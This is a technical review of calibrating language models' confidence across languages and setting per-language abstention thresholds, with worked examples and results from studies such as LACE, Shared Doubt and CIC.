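Suppose a model answers the same number of questions in two languages, X and Y, and in each language gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.6. In X, 80% of the answers at 0.9 and 60% of those at 0.6 are right. In Y, the figures are 60% and 20%. When the two languages are pooled, the accuracies are 70% and 40%, so isotonic regression replaces 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.4. Both corrected values are too low for X and too high for Y.

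The model is now underconfident in X and overconfident in Y, with an ECE of 0.15 in each. The ECE has fallen from 0.35 in Y but tripled in X. A developer who tested only the pooled answers would miss these errors, because the pooled ECE is zero.

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, found this problem in image classifiers. They fitted one temperature to images with many kinds and degrees of distortion. Calibration looked good on the pooled images but was much worse for individual distortions.

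Zhou and colleagues found that LLaMA3's average confidence on MMMLU was 19 percentage points below its accuracy in Japanese and 2 points above it in Yoruba. Fitting one temperature to all 15 languages slightly raised LLaMA3's average expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.224 to 0.234. Aya was overconfident in every language, so the same correction lowered its average ECE from 0.244 to 0.154.

The obvious correction is to fit a separate temperature for each language. Yu and colleagues instead predict a temperature for each input. They fit a temperature for each group of images, then train a linear regression to predict it from the classifier's internal representation. On microscope images of cells, this lowered one classifier's average ECE to 0.029, from 0.098 with a single temperature. On groups not used for fitting, it lowered the average from 0.138 to 0.053. For text, the method could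 work without identifying the language, but they tested it only on images.

### Which questions to use for fitting

| Questions with known answers | What one has to assume | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written in the target language | They resemble the questions users will ask | There may be too few to fit a stable correction |
| Translated questions | The translation keeps the right answer and the difficulty | Defects make the model look less accurate than it is |
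| English questions only | A given score means the same in every language | The model may be overconfident in one language and underconfident in another |

Translation defects in the questions used to fit the correction would make it lower confidence too much. In the earlier example, defects lowered measured accuracy from 60% to 51%, so a correction fitted to those questions would leave confidence about 9 points too low on sound ones. Even well-translated questions can misrepresent what local users ask if they are about, say, American law.

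Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, compared English and target-language questions directly. They used two early multilingual models, XLM-R and mBERT, after training them on English examples. XNLI asks how two sentences are logically related, and XCOPA asks which of two options is the likelier cause or effect. These are the average ECEs in languages other than English:

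| Task and model | No correction | Temperature from English | Temperature from target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, XLM-R | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| XNLI, mBERT | 0.123 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| XCOPA, XLM-R | 0.201 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| XCOPA, mBERT | 0.235 | 0.200 | 0.201 |

English questions provided most of the benefit on XNLI. On XCOPA, which had only 100 target-language examples, those examples did no better than English ones.

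Yang and colleagues compared calibration using 10,600 English questions with calibration using 3,000 questions in seven languages. For mBERT, the English set lowered the average ECE from 0.164 to 0.063, and the multilingual set lowered it to 0.059. They report that the multilingual set also helped in languages it didn't contain. This suggests that the variety of languages matters more than the number of questions, but the difference in ECE is slight and calibration in English became a little worse.

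They also used translations to train the model rather than to fit a temperature. With the same total number of examples, mBERT had an average ECE of 0.122 when all of them were in English and 0.056 when most were translations into five other languages. Translation hardly helped mT5, a model that generates its answers, which had an ECE of 0.233 with English examples only and 0.224 with translations.

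A temperature fitted on English probably worked well in these older studies because the models were mostly overconfident in the other languages too. LLaMA3's results show that this isn't always true, so an English-only correction needs at least a small test in each language.

Developers who can train the model can also use *label smoothing*. They train the model to give the right option a probability slightly below 1, such as 0.9, and divide the rest among the other options. For XLM-R on XCOPA, Ahuja and colleagues found that this alone lowered the ECE to 0.055, far below what temperature scaling achieved. Huang and colleagues report that label smoothing during instruction tuning also improved calibration in newer models, with little loss of accuracy. Neither study included reasoning traces.

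### Reading confidence from earlier layers

A corrected score can still rank answers badly, so some researchers look for a better score inside the model. A language model updates its internal states through a stack of layers. Normally, only the last layer's states go through the final step that turns them into token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied that step to every layer. If $\hat y$ is the answer chosen at the last layer, $h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and $W$ is the model's output matrix, the confidence at that layer is

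$$\mathrm{Conf}_\ell = \bigl[\mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell)\bigr]_{\hat y}$$

The answer is always the one from the last layer. Only the confidence comes from an earlier one.

LLaMA3's calibration in English kept improving up to the last of its 32 layers. In most other languages, calibration was best in the late-intermediate layers, from about layer 24 in LLaMA3 and 26 in Aya. In German, LLaMA3's expected calibration error (ECE) was more than 13 percentage points lower at layer 29 than at the last layer, and in Hindi it was more than 16 points lower.

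Zhou and colleagues suggest that these layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, while the last layer adapts it to a mostly English output. This explanation fits LLaMA3, but Aya's training prioritized many languages, and its best layers also came before the last one.

In overconfident models, an intermediate layer may have a low ECE for a simpler reason. Early layers spread the probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so the confidence in any one answer is close to zero. If confidence ends up above the model's accuracy, it must match that accuracy somewhere in between. A layer with a low ECE would therefore exist even if no layer contained better information about which answers are right. AUROC can distinguish the two explanations, because it rises only if a layer ranks the answers better.

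### Best layer, good layers and LACE

Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of using the earlier layers, each of which relies on labeled questions to choose them:

1. **Best layer** uses the single layer with the lowest average ECE over all languages.
2. **Good layers** averages the probabilities from every layer whose average ECE is lower than the last layer's.
3. **LACE** (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble) chooses the good layers separately for each language and averages those. Any temperature scaling or isotonic regression is also separate for each language.

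If layers 27, 28 and 29 beat the last layer in Swahili and give the chosen answer probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, LACE reports 0.50. These are the average results on separate MMMLU test questions:

| Confidence score | LLaMA3: ECE | Brier | AUROC | Aya: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.641 | 0.244 | 0.305 | 0.683 |
| Last layer + temperature | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.641 | 0.154 | 0.238 | 0.683 |
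| Last layer + isotonic | 0.202 | 0.226 | 0.635 | 0.092 | 0.220 | 0.681 |
| Best layer | 0.143 | 0.228 | 0.714 | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.667 |
| Best layer + temperature | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.714 | 0.093 | 0.225 | 0.667 |
| Good layers | 0.118 | 0.202 | 0.739 | 0.131 | 0.238 | 0.686 |
| Good layers + temperature | 0.113 | 0.200 | 0.739 | 0.102 | 0.222 | 0.686 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.205 | 0.729 | 0.114 | 0.227 | 0.684 |
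| LACE + temperature | 0.043 | 0.197 | 0.734 | 0.049 | 0.219 | 0.685 |
| LACE + isotonic | 0.031 | 0.205 | 0.691 | 0.035 | 0.215 | 0.671 |

LACE has the lowest ECE, but the comparison favors it because its corrections were separate for each language, while the last layer's were the same for all languages. The comparison doesn't include the last layer with a separate temperature for each language, which would show how much of LACE's gain comes from the layers.

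LACE with temperature scaling raised LLaMA3's average AUROC within languages from 0.641 to 0.734. Rescaling the last layer's scores would probably achieve far less, so the earlier layers seem to contain better information. LACE hardly changed Aya's AUROC, and isotonic regression on the last layer alone lowered Aya's Brier score from 0.305 to 0.220, close to the 0.215 of the best version of LACE. Aya's main problem was that its confidence scores were too high, which can be corrected without access to its intermediate layers.

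For LLaMA3, replacing LACE's temperature scaling with isotonic regression lowered ECE from 0.043 to 0.031 but worsened both the Brier score and AUROC.

A test of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 gave a similar result. With isotonic regression, LACE had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.076 for the single best layer. But the single layer had a better Brier score (0.138 against 0.154) and a better AUROC (0.844 against 0.788), so a developer who wants to find wrong answers might prefer the simpler, single-layer method.

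### How many labels LACE needs

Zhou and colleagues call LACE training-free because it doesn't change the model's weights, but it still needs questions with known answers in every language. They used 1,000 per language and tested whether fewer would be enough by comparing the layers chosen with smaller sets to those chosen with all 1,000. Of the layers in either selection, an average of 88% were in both when they used 500 questions, 65% with 200, and 51% with 100. They didn't report how much worse calibration became with the smaller sets, so 500 is a reasonable minimum for stable layer selection but not a proven requirement.

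The labeled questions should also resemble the ones the model will be asked in use. Layers chosen on Belebele, the reading-comprehension set, lowered LLaMA3's ECE on MMMLU from 0.222 to 0.156, while layers chosen on MMMLU lowered it to 0.060.

LACE also needs the language of each question, but occasional mistakes in identifying it have little effect on calibration. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately mislabeled the language of 20% of the questions, LLaMA3's ECE rose only from 0.060 to 0.063.

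### Earlier layers after reasoning

Zhou and colleagues ran only one test with reasoning, on LLaMA3's solutions to school maths problems. The test also covered earlier layers and used scores averaged over the tokens of each solution, such as the average margin.

In every language except English, some late-intermediate layer was much better calibrated than the last layer. The largest drop in expected calibration error (ECE) was in Bengali, where the ECE of the average margin fell from 0.660 at the last layer to 0.016 at layer 23. The average margin at the last layer was about 0.84, but the model got only 18% of the Bengali problems right, so giving every solution a score of 0.18 would produce an ECE as low as layer 23's.

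A fairer test used some problems to choose the layers and others to measure calibration, with 100 problems per language in total. LACE lowered the ECE outside English from 0.384 to 0.193 but raised it in English from 0.148 to 0.181. A classifier that chose a layer from each problem's pattern of confidence, without knowing the language, did about as well as LACE. An ECE of 0.19 is still poor, and the test doesn't show how either method would affect the answer-token probability of a multiple-choice answer after a reasoning trace.

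### The Shared Doubt probe

Labels are hardest to get in low-resource languages, so it would help if a correction learned in one language also worked in others. Kyriakou and colleagues tested this in *Shared Doubt* with their classifier of internal states, known as a *probe*. It first takes a weighted average of the states $h_\ell$ at all the layers, with weights $\alpha_\ell$ that it learns and that add up to 1. A linear classifier with learned values $v$ and $b$ then turns the average into a confidence between 0 and 1:

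$$\bar h = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot\bar h + b)}}$$

A probe trained on French questions was tested on five other languages without retraining. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, gave short open-ended answers without reasoning, so the results may not carry over to multiple-choice answers given after a reasoning trace.

The table shows Qwen3's results on exam questions from Global-MMLU without their options, using the state at the end of the answer. For comparison, it includes probes trained in the test language itself:

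| Test language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, own-language probe | ECE, French probe | ECE, own-language probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26% | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| English | 40% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Polish | 23% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Russian | 22% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 22% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The French probe lost the least discrimination in Spanish, the language closest to French, and the most in Russian and Japanese. On a second set of questions, the loss was 0.01 in Spanish and 0.23 in Japanese, but there was no loss in Russian. Kyriakou and colleagues propose that internal states differ more between distant languages, so the pattern the probe learned in French fits them less well.

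Across all pairs of training and test languages, calibration depended more on whether the model was about equally accurate in both than on linguistic distance. A probe trained on French answers, of which 27% were right, learns to give confidence scores that average about 27%, so its scores will be too low in a language where the model is right more often.

Accuracy can't explain the result in Russian, though. The model was only 5 percentage points less accurate in Russian than in French, but the probe's ECE was 0.42. If the internal states in Russian are all shifted from the French ones in a direction that the probe associates with correct answers, every score would be too high but their order would stay the same. Platt scaling could correct this with a small number of Russian labels, since it can lower all the log-odds by the same amount. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest post-hoc calibration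 as a next step but didn't test it.

The average token probability of the answer, a simpler measure that needs no labels, had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe on the same questions (0.75 in Russian and 0.74 in Japanese, compared with the probe's 0.72). The token probability's ECE was above 0.5, so it would need a correction too.

### Choosing a correction

The best choice depends on how much access a developer has to the model and how many labeled questions they have in each language. This is a reasonable procedure:

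1. **Fix the system first.** Choose the model, the prompt and the reasoning language before fitting anything. A correction fitted to Swahili traces may be wrong for English traces, even if the questions are the same.
2. **Set some questions aside.** In each language, fit the correction on one part of the labeled questions and test it on the rest.
3. **Choose a score that the access allows.** With text only, use stated confidence or self-consistency, converted to log-odds. With token probabilities, the option scores are also available. Only access to internal states makes the layer methods or a probe possible.
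4. **Match the correction to the number of labels.** The table below gives rough guidelines.
5. **Start simple.** Fit a separate temperature to the usual score in each language. Use LACE or a probe only if it improves the Brier score and the AUROC on the questions set aside.

| Labeled questions in the language | Suggested correction |
|---|---|
| None | Borrow a temperature from a related language or a multilingual set, and don't treat the scores as probabilities |
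| About 100 to 500 | Temperature or Platt scaling for that language |
| About 1,000 or more | Compare temperature scaling, isotonic regression and, with internal access, LACE |

The lower limit is small because a single temperature is hard to overfit, but 100 questions determine the model's accuracy only to within about 10 percentage points. Getting within 5 takes about 400 questions. Translated questions can make up a shortage if speakers of the language check a sample for changed meanings and broken options.

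Any threshold for declining to answer should come after the correction, because the correction changes what a score of 0.8 means.

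## When should the system decline to answer?

Even with a corrected confidence score, a system needs a rule for which questions to answer. In *selective prediction*, it answers only when the score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the question to a person. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers.

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time. A threshold of 0.9 gives a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 20%. Lowering it to 0.6 raises coverage to 100% and selective risk to 30%. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage, and a better confidence score gives a lower curve.

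Systems can be compared fairly only at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions they answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model gives far more right answers but also far more wrong ones. These figures don't show which model has the better confidence scores, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of.

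### How costs determine the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it earns $p - (1-p)\lambda$ on average. This is better than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 3 points therefore gives a threshold of 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits Chow (1970) with showing that a rule of this kind is optimal.

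The formula assumes calibrated scores. If Swahili answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, a system that accepts them with a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer loses 3 points per answer on average.

Abstaining can also lose points, and the number may depend on the language. If abstaining loses $d$ points, the threshold becomes $(\lambda - d)/(1+\lambda)$. Suppose a clinic has no doctor who speaks Swahili, so declining a Swahili question loses 2 points. With a penalty of $\lambda = 9$, the threshold for Swahili falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Swahili speakers would then get more wrong answers because their alternative to the model is worse.

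Many organizations would rather set a limit on selective risk, such as 5%, than assign a penalty to each mistake. The limit applies to the average across accepted answers, so the confidence threshold that meets a 5% limit can be well below 0.95. For example, if half of the accepted answers are right 99% of the time and the other half 91%, the selective risk is 5%.

### One threshold in 51 languages

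*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a threshold of 0.9 on models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that return a probability for each of a fixed set of options. The models had to choose what the user wanted from 59 options for 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages. For the request "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so the system would accept only the English answer.

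Yao and colleagues also translated every request into English with another model and ran the test again:

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage, Swahili translated into English | 58% | 72% | 76% |
| Selective risk, English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Selective risk, Swahili | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
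| Selective risk, Swahili translated into English | 7.1% | 4.8% | 6.1% |

The Swahili answers that passed the threshold were nearly as reliable as the English ones, but far fewer passed. With all three models, coverage was lower in each of the 50 other languages than in English. Even among requests that a model got right in both languages, its English answer passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average.

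Calibration error doesn't reveal this problem, because a model can be well calibrated in two languages but less certain in one of them. For gpt-6-luna, the ECE in every language was within 1.8 percentage points of its value in English, but coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English.

Lower accuracy in the other languages explains only part of the gap in coverage. When Yao and colleagues adjusted the results as if every language had an accuracy of 75%, English coverage was still 6.9 to 9.0 points higher than the average for the other languages. Poor translations into those languages can't fully explain the gap either, because it also appeared in a smaller test where native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests and people translated them into English. When a model got both versions of a request right, it accepted the English translation 25 to 33 points more often than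 the original.

Translating the input into English reduced the average gap on questions answered correctly in both languages to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. But selective risk in Swahili rose for two of the three models, so some of the extra coverage came with extra mistakes. Translation also helped some languages less than others. Khmer had the lowest coverage after translation, between 45% and 60%.

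A single threshold can also let through too many wrong answers, as it did for Tamil in Du and colleagues' tests. On XNLI, the task about how two sentences are related, gpt-6-luna's selective risk at 0.9 was highest in Urdu, at 29%.

None of these models wrote a reasoning trace. Alfarano and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning in English could make thresholds work more evenly across languages, but a developer would need to measure coverage and selective risk in each one to find out.

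### Equal thresholds, equal coverage or equal risk

The obvious response is to give each language its own threshold, but that requires deciding what to make equal. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated in English and Swahili, and it answers 100 questions in each:

| Confidence | English answers | Swahili answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 40 |
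| 0.50 | 0 | 20 |

Here are three ways of treating the languages equally:

| What is equal | English threshold | English coverage and risk | Swahili threshold | Swahili coverage and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 | 80%, 5% | 0.90 | 40%, 10% |
| Coverage | 0.90 | 80%, 5% | 0.70 | 80%, 20% |
| Selective risk | 0.70 | 100%, 10% | 0.90 | 40%, 10% |

Recalibration can't remove the conflict, since the scores are already calibrated. Two languages can have the same coverage and the same selective risk only where their risk-coverage curves meet. If the model knows less in Swahili than in English, its Swahili curve will usually be higher at every level of coverage, and matching the two languages would require deliberately making the English service worse.

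Yao and colleagues' data show the same conflict. They used half of the requests to fit a separate threshold for each language, with a target of 5% selective risk, and tested them on the other half. English coverage was 17 to 19 points above the average for the other languages. Translating the requests first reduced this lead to between 7 and 14 points.

For high-stakes questions, equal selective risk is the most defensible of the three, because a wrong answer is as dangerous in Swahili as in English. But it leaves more Swahili speakers without an answer, so it is fair only if they can get help another way.

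### Why a good AUROC may not be enough

Whether a model can meet a strict limit on selective risk depends on its highest-confidence answers, while AUROC covers all pairs of right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 70 right and 30 wrong answers. It assigns its highest confidence score to 60 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, and the same lower score to the rest. The AUROC is about 0.83, but even the strictest threshold accepts 6 wrong answers out of 66, so selective risk can't fall below 9%.

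Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this problem in practice. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on English trivia and medical questions with short answers and no options. To compute *semantic entropy*, one of their scores, they sampled several answers, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely they were spread over the groups. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.75 and 0.88. It was 0.84 for Qwen3 4B, but many of that model's answers had an entropy of zero. These included both right and wrong answers, which no entropy threshold can separate.

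The consequences were clearest for Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a biomedical question set. With entropy-based scores, the selective risk (the error rate on the questions the system answered) never fell below 15% unless the system declined nearly everything. When Phillips and colleagues tuned the threshold on one set of questions to keep the error rate under a stricter limit, the error rate on new questions was well above that limit.

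Combining entropy with a probe of the model's internal states lowered the minimum risk, because the probe gave different scores to answers with the same entropy. Adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help on the hardest medical set, where the models were less accurate. The probe also needs labeled questions.

Self-consistency has the same weakness, since no threshold can exclude a unanimous wrong answer without excluding every answer.

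### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Even with a good score, a threshold that looks safe on the questions used to choose it may fail on new ones. With Yao and colleagues' separate thresholds, selective risk stayed within 5% on the requests used for fitting but exceeded 5% on new requests about half the time. This is expected because a threshold that just meets the limit on one sample is about as likely to miss it as to meet it on the next.

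A safer method is to allow for bad luck in the sample. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe such a method, called CIC, and Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, describe a very similar one:

1. Run the model on a *calibration set* of questions with known answers, and record each answer's score and whether it is right.
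2. For each possible threshold, count the accepted answers, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true selective risk.
4. Choose the threshold with the highest coverage whose upper bound is within the limit. If there is none, abstain on everything.

Both papers use the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. It is the error rate $R$ at which a sample of $n$ answers would have $k$ or fewer errors with probability $\delta$:

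$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}R^i(1-R)^{n-i} = \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is at least as high as the true risk in at least 95% of calibration samples. If 4 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed risk is 2% and the bound is about 4.5%, so the threshold meets a risk limit of 5%. With 5 errors, the bound rises to about 5.2% and the threshold no longer meets the limit.

Both papers also test a simpler bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the observed risk. For 4 errors in 200 answers, it gives 10.7%. This bound is so loose that meeting a 5% limit would require 600 accepted answers with no errors.

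Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. These are results on the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA with a limit of 5% and the Clopper–Pearson bound, over 100 random divisions of the questions:

| Model | Error rate without abstaining | Divisions with no valid threshold | Selective risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 0 | 4.4% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 0 | 4.1% | 39% |
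| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 86 | 5.5% | 4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.0% | 100 | – | – |

The method can't make a weak model useful at a strict limit. The best it can do is show that no acceptable threshold exists.

Vicuna 13B's average risk of 5.5% suggests that the experiment doesn't follow the procedure in the proof. The proof covers a list of thresholds chosen in advance, with $\delta$ divided by the length of the list. The published algorithm tries every score in the calibration set without dividing $\delta$. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method must stop at the first threshold that fails, and their algorithm continues. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance.

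Wang and colleagues argue that their method needs no correction because risk normally rises as the threshold loosens. At a risk limit of 15%, the method kept 85% of Qwen2.5 14B's correct answers on CommonsenseQA, compared with 49% for an earlier method. The average selective risk was 14.2% when half of the questions were used for calibration and 13.1% when a tenth were, because a smaller sample gives a higher bound and therefore a stricter threshold.

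An average risk of 4.5% could include many samples above the 5% limit, so average risk isn't quite the right test of either method. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) separately measures how often the chosen threshold lets risk exceed that limit.

The guarantees also require future questions to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A new exam, dialect or prompt could break this assumption unnoticed. Moon shows the effect of such a shift on a related method, which converts P(True) into a calibrated probability and answers if that probability exceeds a threshold. When he fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of short factual questions, a threshold of 0.75 gave a worse score than never answering.

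### How many answers a guarantee needs

The calculation is simplest for one threshold chosen in advance and a calibration sample with no errors. If the true selective risk were $R$, the probability of $n$ correct answers in a row would be $(1-R)^n$. To support a risk below $R$ with confidence $1-\delta$, this probability must be at most $\delta$, so

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-R)}$$

For a risk of 5% at 95% confidence, this is ln 0.05/ln 0.95 = 58.4, or 59 answers.

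A system with 22 languages has 22 chances to be unlucky. To be 95% confident that all the claims are true together, a simple correction divides $\delta$ by 22, which gives ln(0.05/22)/ln 0.95 = 118.7, or 119 answers in each language:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Accepted answers with no errors |
|---|---|
| Risk below 5% in one language | 59 |
| Risk below 1% in one language | 299 |
| Risk below 5% in all of 22 languages | 119 in each, 2,618 in total |
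| Risk below 1% in all of 22 languages | 606 in each, 13,332 in total |

These are minimums, and a single error raises the first number from 59 to 93. Even if a threshold's true risk is 2%, below the 5% limit, there is only a 30% chance that 59 answers will contain no errors.

Only accepted answers count, so a language with low coverage needs more labeled questions. At gpt-6-luna's coverage in Yao and colleagues' test, getting 119 accepted answers would take about 200 labeled questions in English and 330 in Swahili.

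### Why a guarantee must cover each language

A guarantee that covers all languages together can hide a high error rate in one of them. Suppose a system accepts 900 English answers, of which 3% are wrong, and 100 Swahili answers, of which 20% are wrong. Its overall selective risk is 4.7%, so it would meet a 5% guarantee even though Swahili speakers get wrong answers four times as often as the guarantee suggests. The guarantee could also fail if Swahili made up a larger share of the accepted answers. If the two languages had equal shares and the same error rates as before, the overall risk would be 11.5%.

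Yao and colleagues cite Vangala and Navya (2026), who used *conformal prediction*, a method that returns a set of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. With one threshold for all languages, the sets met this target on average, but in Somali they included the right label only 77.5% of the time. Setting a separate threshold for each language, using 100 to 200 labeled examples per language, fixed this.

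A limit on selective risk seems to need more labels than that. Yao and colleagues looked for a threshold in each language that would keep the risk within 5% at 90% confidence. They tested thresholds from 0.99 downward and stopped at the first failure. This is how often they found one:

| Labeled requests per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
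| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

Coverage remained unequal across languages. With 500 labels, Perplexity Decider could answer 78% of English requests and an average of 46% in the other languages. This average counts a language as 0% if no threshold passed.

### Sending uncertain questions to a larger model

A system can pass the questions it is least confident about to a larger model instead of abstaining. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* tests this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with small (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) and large (3 to 4 billion) versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. None of the models reasoned before answering. The router sent the large model the half of the questions with the smallest gap between the two most likely options.

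This raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points on Belebele, and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on a set of questions about the topic of a text, compared with sending on a random half. On the harder exam questions of MMLU-ProX-Lite, the difference was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

Routing questions to a larger model helps only if low confidence identifies mistakes that the larger model can correct. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, low confidence didn't reliably identify such mistakes. Even among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. The larger models were also wrong on most questions, so a high-stakes system would need a confidence threshold below which it declines to give their answers too.

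With a shared ranking across languages, the router also sent different proportions of each language's questions to a better model, with a gap of up to 30 percentage points between languages. English often lost out because the small models tended to be more confident in English, and low-confidence questions went to the better model instead of being refused. On average, the router sent on only 44% of English questions, compared with 51% to 53% in the other languages.

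Sending the same share of questions in every language to the larger model removed this gap. Overall accuracy changed detectably in only two of nine comparisons, by less than 0.7 points in each. But this didn't consistently make accuracy more equal across languages.

### Letting the model decide for itself

A developer could also state the scoring rule in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Moon tested this with a rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining, so the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above $t$. The main test used short factual questions in English and 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

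The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold $t$ did. At $t = 0.75$, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than 1 point. Without it, raising $t$ slightly reduced abstention. Some models also declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if their estimated chance of being right stayed the same.

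Even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, their decisions about whether to answer barely changed with the threshold, so poor probability estimates weren't the only problem.

Larger models may do somewhat better. Wu and colleagues (2025), as described by Moon, found that leading models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty for mistakes grew, but not in the way that would have earned the most points.

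Moon also trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow the rule. It answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 and 31% at the stricter threshold of 0.5. At 0.75 it answered about 1%. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%.

Zhang and colleagues compared models trained to abstain with models trained only to answer correctly, whose answers they then filtered with a separate confidence score. On English factual questions, the filtered models had a selective risk 1.5 percentage points lower on average than TruthRL, the best of three abstention methods, at the same coverage. Retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining usually moved its coverage by less than 5 points. With a separate confidence score, a developer can change the threshold at any time and set a different one for each language.

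## What must an evaluation show before high-stakes use?

A clinic that plans to use a model should test the complete system, because changing the model, the prompt, the reasoning language or the correction can make earlier results useless. It also needs test questions in every language its patients speak. These are some of the collections it could start from:

| Collection | Languages | Translation | Content | Likely exposure in training |
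|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 115, in 122 varieties | Human | Questions about short passages | Passages come from a public translation benchmark |
| MMMLU | 15 | Human | Exam questions from MMLU | English originals have been public for years |
| Global-MMLU | 42 | Partly machine | Exam questions from MMLU, with a culturally sensitive subset | Same as MMMLU |
| MMLU-ProX | 29 | Translated from English | Harder exam questions with up to ten options | English originals are also public |
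| MultiNRC | 3 | None | Reasoning questions by native speakers | No older English original |

Belebele mainly tests reading. Writers made 900 English questions that can be answered from a short passage without outside knowledge, and people fluent in English and the target language translated them (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2024, *The BELEBELE Benchmark*). Poor results in Swahili therefore suggest that a model has trouble reading Swahili, but good results are little evidence of medical knowledge. The MMLU sets do test knowledge, though some of it is knowledge few people outside the United States need.

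If a model saw a question during training, it may remember the answer, and its confidence will then look more reliable than it would on new questions. Remembering answers might help most in English, which would exaggerate the gap between languages. Translating the question doesn't remove the problem, because the model could still recognize it and recall the English answer. Bandarkar and colleagues left the model BLOOMZ out of their analysis because its training had included FLORES-200, the source of Belebele's passages.

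Questions written by native speakers avoid translation errors and are closer to what local users ask. But if the Swahili and English questions differ, a gap in the results may only mean that one set was harder. A good evaluation needs translated questions to compare languages and native ones to estimate how well the system will work in practice. For a clinic, local doctors could write the native questions and keep them unpublished.

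### Human and machine translation

Sapenov and Savelka (2026), in *mmPISA-bench*, compared human and machine translations directly. They took 25 multiple-choice questions from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, in official versions in 43 languages. They then made a second version of each with Google Translate. The models answered every version five times, with these average accuracies:

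| Model | Official translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 78.9% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high effort | 96.6% | 97.4% |

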